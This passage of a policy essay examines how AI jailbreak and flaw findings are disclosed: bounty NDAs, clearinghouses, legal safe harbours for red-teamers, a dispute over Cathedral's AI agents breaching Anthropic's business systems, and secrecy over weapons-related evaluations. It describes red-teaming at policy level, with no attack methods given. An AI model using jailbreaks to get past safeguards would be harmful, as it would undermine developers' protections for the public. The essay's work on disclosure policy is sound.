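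Developers also judge for themselves how serious a jailbreak is, often by criteria they don't publish. They have a reason to understate its severity, since they like to announce that their models withstood outside testing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits gives them another, because an acknowledged report could later help a victim prove that the developer knew of the danger.

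Anthropic's programme for Fable 5 shows that a developer can offer better terms. Anthropic opened the programme after the US government reportedly cut off access to the model, within days of its launch, over an alleged cyber jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that outside pressure, more than the severity of the risk, explains why Anthropic treats cyber jailbreaks more openly than weapons jailbreaks. Safety may also be a reason, because a chemical weapon recipe stays dangerous after the developer has fixed the jailbreak that produced it. That would justify keeping the model's answers secret, but it would not justify stopping a researcher from telling a government that the jailbreak exists.

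### What reformers propose

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose keeping NDAs but limiting them to harmful outputs and full prompts. Researchers could describe their work in general terms once the developer had fixed the problem or a reasonable period had passed, and could warn governments and other affected developers at any time. Developers would publish their criteria for judging severity and ideally allow appeals to an independent expert. They would also share jailbreak data with one another and accept reports all year, rather than only during bounties that last a month or two.

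Later, an independent clearinghouse would take over much of this. It would accept and grade reports, tell all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time, and give them a limited period to act before the researcher published. Developers would fund the rewards. The clearinghouse would also publish how long each developer took to fix jailbreaks, so that outsiders could see whether private reports had any effect.

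The new NDA terms are the easiest of these changes to make, because a developer could adopt them immediately without waiting for its rivals. The clearinghouse would need every developer to cooperate, and it would have to keep any jailbreak it sent to several companies from leaking.

Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a broader system in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), with a standard form for AI flaw reports, disclosure programmes at every major developer, and a centre to send each report to everyone affected. "Flaws" include safety and trustworthiness problems as well as security ones, so a researcher could report a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice. A standard form matters because a useful report has to specify the exact model version and how often the problem occurs, and many people would leave these details out of an email.

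Parts of this now exist. In July 2026, researchers from six US universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends AI flaw reports to CERT/CC. Anthropic, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has published a common scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks. FLARE-AI is at an early stage and still depends on developers choosing to respond. CERT/CC's expertise is in software, so it would need outside help to judge a biological weapons jailbreak. It may also have less time to spare, because AI tools like the ones Anthropic is building find software flaws faster and more cheaply than before.

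### Safe harbours for testers

Someone who tests a model without an invitation usually breaks the developer's terms of service, which forbid users to seek harmful answers. The developer can close the tester's account or sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) asks developers for two promises. A *legal* safe harbour would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits if they followed the rules on disclosure. A *technical* safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. Independent reviewers or a proper appeals process would decide who qualified for this second protection. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the idea.

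The technical promise probably matters more day to day than the legal one. A company rarely wants the publicity of suing a university researcher, but an automated system can suspend the researcher's account in seconds and end the study.

US law gives AI testers only partial protection. In 2022, the Justice Department said it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer at HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, told CyberScoop that this policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). A test for harmful advice, for example, may not count as a search for a security flaw. The policy also doesn't stop a company from suing.

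HackerOne now offers its clients an AI Research Safe Harbor. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, and to support researchers if others bring claims over authorised work. According to HackerOne, adopting it does not change which systems a company's programme covers, so a company could adopt it without inviting anyone to test for jailbreaks. HackerOne's guide covers legal action but not account suspensions.

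The EU's Code of Practice goes further for some evaluators, because it forbids retaliation against them for publishing.

HackerOne also says that a company should not decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith. If the two sides disagree, they should look to the security field's best practices, and the company should not withdraw protection retroactively. Anthropic, whose bounty HackerOne hosts, instead promises not to sue researchers who, "in our sole determination", make a good-faith effort to follow its policy. Researchers therefore can't be certain of protection until Anthropic has judged their work, after the testing is over.

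### The dispute between Anthropic and Cathedral

In October 2026, the security start-up Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had reached Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. Former staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's disbanded US government project, had founded the company months earlier. The test was of ordinary company software, not Claude, but Anthropic and Cathedral disagreed about things that a developer and someone testing its models could also disagree about.

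Cathedral carried out the work under Anthropic's programme for outside security researchers. In its draft report, Cathedral said that the agents had reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and Slack messages about advanced models, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026). Cathedral said it had kept its data access to an absolute minimum, in line with best practice. It presented the results as a warning that weaknesses in everyday business software could endanger the country's most sensitive technology.

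Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems. These contained some business contacts and basic account records, but it said Cathedral had not reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and it had cut off access the same day. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications, breaking some of the bounty's rules and failing to disclose everything it had done, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026).

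Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report for the *Washington Post*. He thought that Cathedral had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better. His assessment doesn't show whether Cathedral followed the rules, because a tester can find a significant problem and still break them.

Anthropic's safe harbour protects researchers only if they exploit a flaw no more than is "minimally required" to prove that it exists, avoid reading the company's data, and report any data they see by accident. Cathedral says it kept access to a minimum, which sounds like this standard, but people can disagree about how many messages a tester needs to open to prove a flaw exists. If Cathedral left some of its activity out of its report, as Anthropic alleges, its claim to protection would be much weaker.

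Researchers also must wait for Anthropic's written confirmation before they tell anyone else that a flaw exists. The bounty's own terms set no deadline for that confirmation, though they refer researchers to HackerOne's general guidelines. The press accounts don't reveal whether Cathedral had permission when the *Washington Post* reviewed its draft.

Cathedral's agents got in through other companies' software, and Anthropic can't waive those companies' right to sue. One version of Anthropic's disclosure policy excludes systems that third parties own or operate, but that version may no longer have applied in October, and Anthropic has not publicly linked its complaint to that version. Someone who tests a model through another company's app could face the same problem, because the app's owner may not have promised not to sue, even if the model's developer has.

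The accounts mention no lawsuit. Both companies had commercial reasons to describe the incident in their own favour. Cathedral sells security to the government, and investors had valued it at $1.4 billion (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. Neither was well placed to judge whether Cathedral had acted in good faith, but Anthropic's terms let Anthropic decide. An independent reviewer could have compared the agents' activity logs with the bounty's rules and decided whether the safe harbour applied, without publishing how the agents got in.

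## Which findings may be kept from the public for safety or national security?

Apart from a developer's commercial reasons, there are three main grounds for keeping a finding from the public: it might help an attacker, the law might make it secret, or a developer might have given the information to a government in confidence. AI evaluators can often announce that a flaw exists without explaining how to exploit it, as security researchers usually can, but for some findings the two are harder to separate.

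| Ground for silence | What it covers | Who decides | Can an evaluator usually publish its conclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help to attackers | Weapons questions and answers, jailbreaks, attack methods | The evaluator and the developer | Yes |
| Classification | Information the US government produces or controls, and nuclear weapons data from anyone | Government officials | Not if the conclusion is itself classified |
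| Confidence | What developers give to government testers | The agreement and freedom of information law | Yes, unless its own contract forbids it |

### Publishing the conclusion without the method

In a biological weapons test, the conclusion might be that novices with the model completed far more of a task than novices with only a search engine. The method is the part that would help an attacker. It includes the questions, the correct answers, the model's replies and any prompts that got past its safeguards.

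The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, posted in July 2026, argues that evaluators should be as transparent as possible by default. They should at least publish a test's purpose, an outline of its method, the model's version and settings, the uncertainty in the results, and any conflicts of interest. They should withhold dangerous datasets and jailbreak techniques. They should also withhold many test questions, but for a different reason. Developers' models may be trained on published questions, which would make later scores meaningless.

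Instead of publishing a dangerous dataset, an evaluator can describe how it built and checked the questions, and perhaps give some invented examples. It can also publish statistics, such as a 95 per cent confidence interval of 74 to 89 for a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Readers can then tell, without seeing the questions, that a rival model's score of 87 may not mean it is better.

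The institute would give governments and other trusted bodies more detail, and give developers enough to fix the problem. In the hypothetical dispute over a biological weapons finding, the public would learn what the evaluator concluded and that the developer disagreed. Government biologists could read the test questions and judge whether they tested more than textbook knowledge.

This division is sensible, but it relies on the evaluator's judgement about what is dangerous. An evaluator could also cite safety to avoid revealing a badly designed test, so a second expert should read whatever the evaluator withholds.

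Occasionally, publishing even the conclusion is risky too. If a company has published a model's weights and users can easily strip out its safeguards, an evaluator that names the model tells attackers which one to download. That could justify a few weeks' delay while others prepare defences, but not permanent silence, because attackers can discover the danger by trying the model.

### The bird flu papers

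Biologists had a similar argument in 2011. Two teams with US government funding, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from person to person. Fouchier's team sent its paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka's to *Nature*.

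In December 2011 the US government asked both journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out details that would let others repeat the experiments. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, had recommended this. The request was not binding, but the journals were willing to consider it if the government could get the missing details to scientists who needed them, for example to spot dangerous mutations in wild viruses.

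Nobody set up a way to do this in time. Since 1985, US policy had been either to classify federally funded basic research or to leave it unrestricted, which left little room for a partly secret paper. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting, mostly flu researchers, favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay. The advisory board then read revised versions and heard new evidence, some of it classified. In March it supported full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published in May and *Science* in June.

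That March, the government also adopted a policy that required agencies to review research they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, and to plan how to reduce the risks. If that was not enough, agencies could ask researchers to redact their papers, or could classify the work or stop funding it. In October 2014 the government paused new funding for experiments likely to make flu and certain coronaviruses more dangerous.

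The board's original request was close to what the Canadian institute now recommends, and it failed mainly because nobody had arranged who would receive the secret part. AI evaluators have an easier task because a jailbreak is mostly useful to the few developers whose models it works on, while flu laboratories around the world had a use for the mutations. Governments also already have a group of possible recipients, an international network of AI institutes whose ten members include Canada, the UK and the US, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposed that the British and American institutes share some categories of information with this network, withhold others, and decide the rest case by case.

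The biosecurity board also became involved only after the experiments were over and Fouchier had described his results at a conference. An evaluator and a developer can avoid this by agreeing before a test which results they would withhold and who would still receive them.

### Why nuclear findings are different

In the United States, ordinary classification applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls. An evaluator that independently tests a model's hacking skills with its own questions does not create classified information, even if the results are alarming.

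Findings about nuclear weapons are an exception. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, which Congress kept when it rewrote the Act in 1954. The category covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, and on producing the nuclear material for them, unless the government has declassified it. The data is restricted no matter who produced it, so lawyers often call it "born secret". People who reveal it with reason to believe that this will harm the United States or help a foreign country can go to prison for up to ten years.

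Courts have hardly tested this rule. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article about how hydrogen bombs work. Its author, Howard Morland, said he had relied on unclassified sources. A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked the article, but the government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information. No appeals court decided whether the rule was constitutional.

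A language model can combine scattered public facts into something more revealing, as Morland did, so its answer might be Restricted Data even if the model never trained on a secret document. An evaluator without a security clearance would struggle to score that answer, because the people who know whether it is right are not allowed to say. Publishing the transcript could be a crime, and even announcing that the answer was correct could reveal a secret.

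In its 2024 system card for o1, OpenAI acknowledged that its assessment of nuclear weapons development was limited because its tests used no classified information or Restricted Data. Anthropic has relied on the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for US nuclear warheads, to test its models, and has not published the results. In 2025, however, Anthropic and the agency announced that they had built a filter that separated worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones with 96 per cent accuracy in preliminary tests.

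An independent evaluator may have to keep secret its conclusion about a model's nuclear risks as well as the method behind it. It can at least tell readers whether anyone with the necessary clearance has tested the model, so that they don't mistake silence for a good result.

### The June 2026 order

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, placed some findings about hacking under official secrecy. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), requires agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross it.

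The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early. The 30 days come before the partners' access, so the government may see a model well over a month before the public does. The order rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models.

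There are good reasons to classify the test questions. They could reveal attack methods that the NSA knows about, and developers who saw them could train their models to pass. Secrecy is harder to justify for the threshold, because outsiders who don't know what it is can't tell whether the NSA has treated two rival companies equally. But publishing the threshold might help a developer stop just short of it.

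Agencies can share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". An evaluator that learned a classified result this way could not disclose it, but could still publish similar results from independent tests if its contract with the developer allowed it. The benchmark measures only hacking, so it would not cover the weapons finding.

### What governments learn in confidence

CAISI, the US testing body, works under voluntary agreements with developers. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of models not yet released, according to a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal. That month Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give it early access, and the agency announced that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their agreements.

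CAISI has published far fewer reports than that. In 2024 it and the UK's AISI released joint results for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In September 2025 it published a critical evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose weights anyone can download. In June 2026 officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while they implemented the new order, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The order itself does not require a pause. The *Journal*'s unnamed sources expected CAISI to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

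*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that the British institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. The institute announced in 2024 that it would publish selected results but withhold proprietary, sensitive and national security information, and would keep its detailed methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate the tests. In May 2024 it published results for five models, identified only by colours such as Red and Purple. Customers can't use anonymous results to decide which model to avoid, though the results can still show the public how capable models are becoming.

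A journalist could try to get an unpublished evaluation through a freedom of information request, but in the United States, agencies can withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information that they obtained from someone else. The Supreme Court made withholding easier in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), which held that information is confidential if the company normally keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The company need not show that disclosure would cause it substantial competitive harm. Federal employees who leak trade secrets can lose their jobs and go to prison.

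A developer's description of its model would clearly qualify for this exemption, but CAISI's own test results might not, because CAISI produced them. In *Bloomberg v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2010), the Second Circuit ordered the central bank to release details of its emergency loans, partly because the bank had generated that information instead of obtaining it from the borrowers. On that reasoning, CAISI might have to release a bare conclusion about a model, with the developer's secrets removed. However, federal laboratories can protect some results of joint research with companies for up to five years, and that protection could apply if CAISI tested the model under a joint research agreement.

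UK law makes a similar distinction. The government can refuse to release information it received from someone else if disclosure would be a breach of confidence that a court would act on. If it withholds its own results because releasing them would harm a company's commercial interests, it must show that the public interest in secrecy outweighs that in disclosure. An applicant who disagrees can appeal to the Information Commissioner, who is independent of ministers. The case for releasing a conclusion about the weapons finding would be strong, though the government could also cite national security.

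### The unpublished White House framework

The US government has kept both the rules and the results of its testing secret. On 3 August 2026 the White House announced that it had completed the voluntary framework, but it would not reveal the contents. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out that the June order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. An official replied that "just because things are unclassified" didn't mean the administration would "broadcast them to everyone".

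The next day, staff from Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies went to Washington to review the framework. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Some details leaked, including an exemption for lower-cost open models that affects both competition and safety, reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026).

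On 9 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 27 other organisations asked the president to publish the framework (ARI, 2026). They ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress. They accepted that the government might have legitimate reasons to withhold parts of it, but wanted the standards, requirements, structure and operational details disclosed. They argued that rules known only to the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers, and that Congress needed to see the rules before passing its own.

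Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had already sued for the documents. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) alleges that Congress had not seen the rules either, and questions how voluntary the system is. In June, the Commerce Department gave a leading developer ninety minutes to comply with a directive, and the developer suspended worldwide access to its most advanced models. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and says the government used export controls.

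The White House science office soon released 132 pages, but almost all of the content was blacked out, as Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, showed with screenshots. On 30 October the government refused to release any of another 30 records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises its reasons:

- The framework itself, which is only seven pages long, is exempt on grounds of national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the privileges for internal government advice.
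- A draft executive order that discusses the legal authority for the system is exempt as internal advice.
- Another 28 records, mostly emails telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access, would reveal confidential customer lists as well as harm national security.

The government's best argument concerns the customer lists, which companies would reasonably expect it to protect. Its case for withholding the whole framework looks weaker. The national security exemption covers only properly classified information, and in August an official implied that the framework was unclassified. Officials can classify a document after someone requests it if they follow stricter procedures, so the framework could have been unclassified in August and properly classified later. But that classification would be hard to defend if employees without clearances had read the text at the August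 meeting.

The privilege for internal advice generally protects the discussion before a decision, not the policy an agency adopts. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users* (2001), the Supreme Court refused to treat an agency's exchanges with outside groups as internal when those groups were pursuing their own interests. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave the White House feedback on a draft of the framework. But the government also claims a privilege for presidential communications, which can cover final documents. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these claims.

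Whatever the courts decide, most of a procedural document should be safe to publish. A foreign hacker would gain little from learning how a developer applies for a review, how long officials keep a model, or whether evaluators can publish their results. Before agreeing to take part, evaluators need to know whether they can publish.

### Who could check a claim of secrecy?

Governments have sometimes used national security to hide a safety problem. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians killed in a bomber crash asked for the Air Force's accident report. The government said the plane had been testing secret equipment, and the Supreme Court let it withhold the report without any judge reading it. The report, made public decades later, described maintenance failures and revealed little about the equipment. A later court declined to find that the government had lied,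 because even minor details about the plane might have been sensitive in 1953. Still, an independent reader at the time could have told the widows whether the whole report had to stay secret.

| Reviewer | Can they read everything? | Do they understand AI testing? | Can they overrule officials? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A judge in a freedom of information case | Yes, in private | Rarely | Yes, but judges usually defer on national security |
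| Cleared government staff, such as an inspector general's office | Usually | If the office hires experts | No, but they can report to Congress |
| A congressional committee | If officials cooperate or obey a subpoena | A few staff may | Partly, through votes, budgets and new laws |
| A board with outside experts | Only if a law or order gives them access | Yes | Only if a law lets them |

Cleared staff could start soonest, because the government already has inspectors general and procedures for handling secrets. The government could also clear some outside evaluators, but they might then have to submit future writing on the subject for official review. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), a former CIA officer lost all the profits from his book because he skipped such a review, even though the government did not claim that the book contained classified information. An organisation whose main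 value is that it can speak publicly should be careful about having all its staff cleared.

A legislative committee is more independent of the officials who want secrecy. Congress's intelligence committees already oversee the NSA and can question its director in private. Since 1976, Senate rules have allowed the full Senate to vote to release classified information over the president's objection. But committee members have little time and are seldom experts, so they could easily miss a flaw in a technical argument. They may also protect a president of their own party.

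A board that includes outside experts would be best placed to judge whether a jailbreak or a biological test is too dangerous to publish. In one possible membership, from a draft bill by the Office of Senator Warner (2026), agencies including the NSA would choose some members, who would serve alongside experts in designing AI evaluations and technical experts from inside and outside the industry. Members from AI companies should not vote on findings about their employers or competitors.

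The board and a committee could work together. The board would read the withheld material and publish whether it agreed with the decision to withhold it, and the committee could demand documents if officials refused to cooperate. The H5N1 board did something like this in 2012, when it voted 12–6 on Fouchier's paper. The public could see from the vote that well-informed people disagreed about the danger, and the vote didn't reveal any of the mutations.
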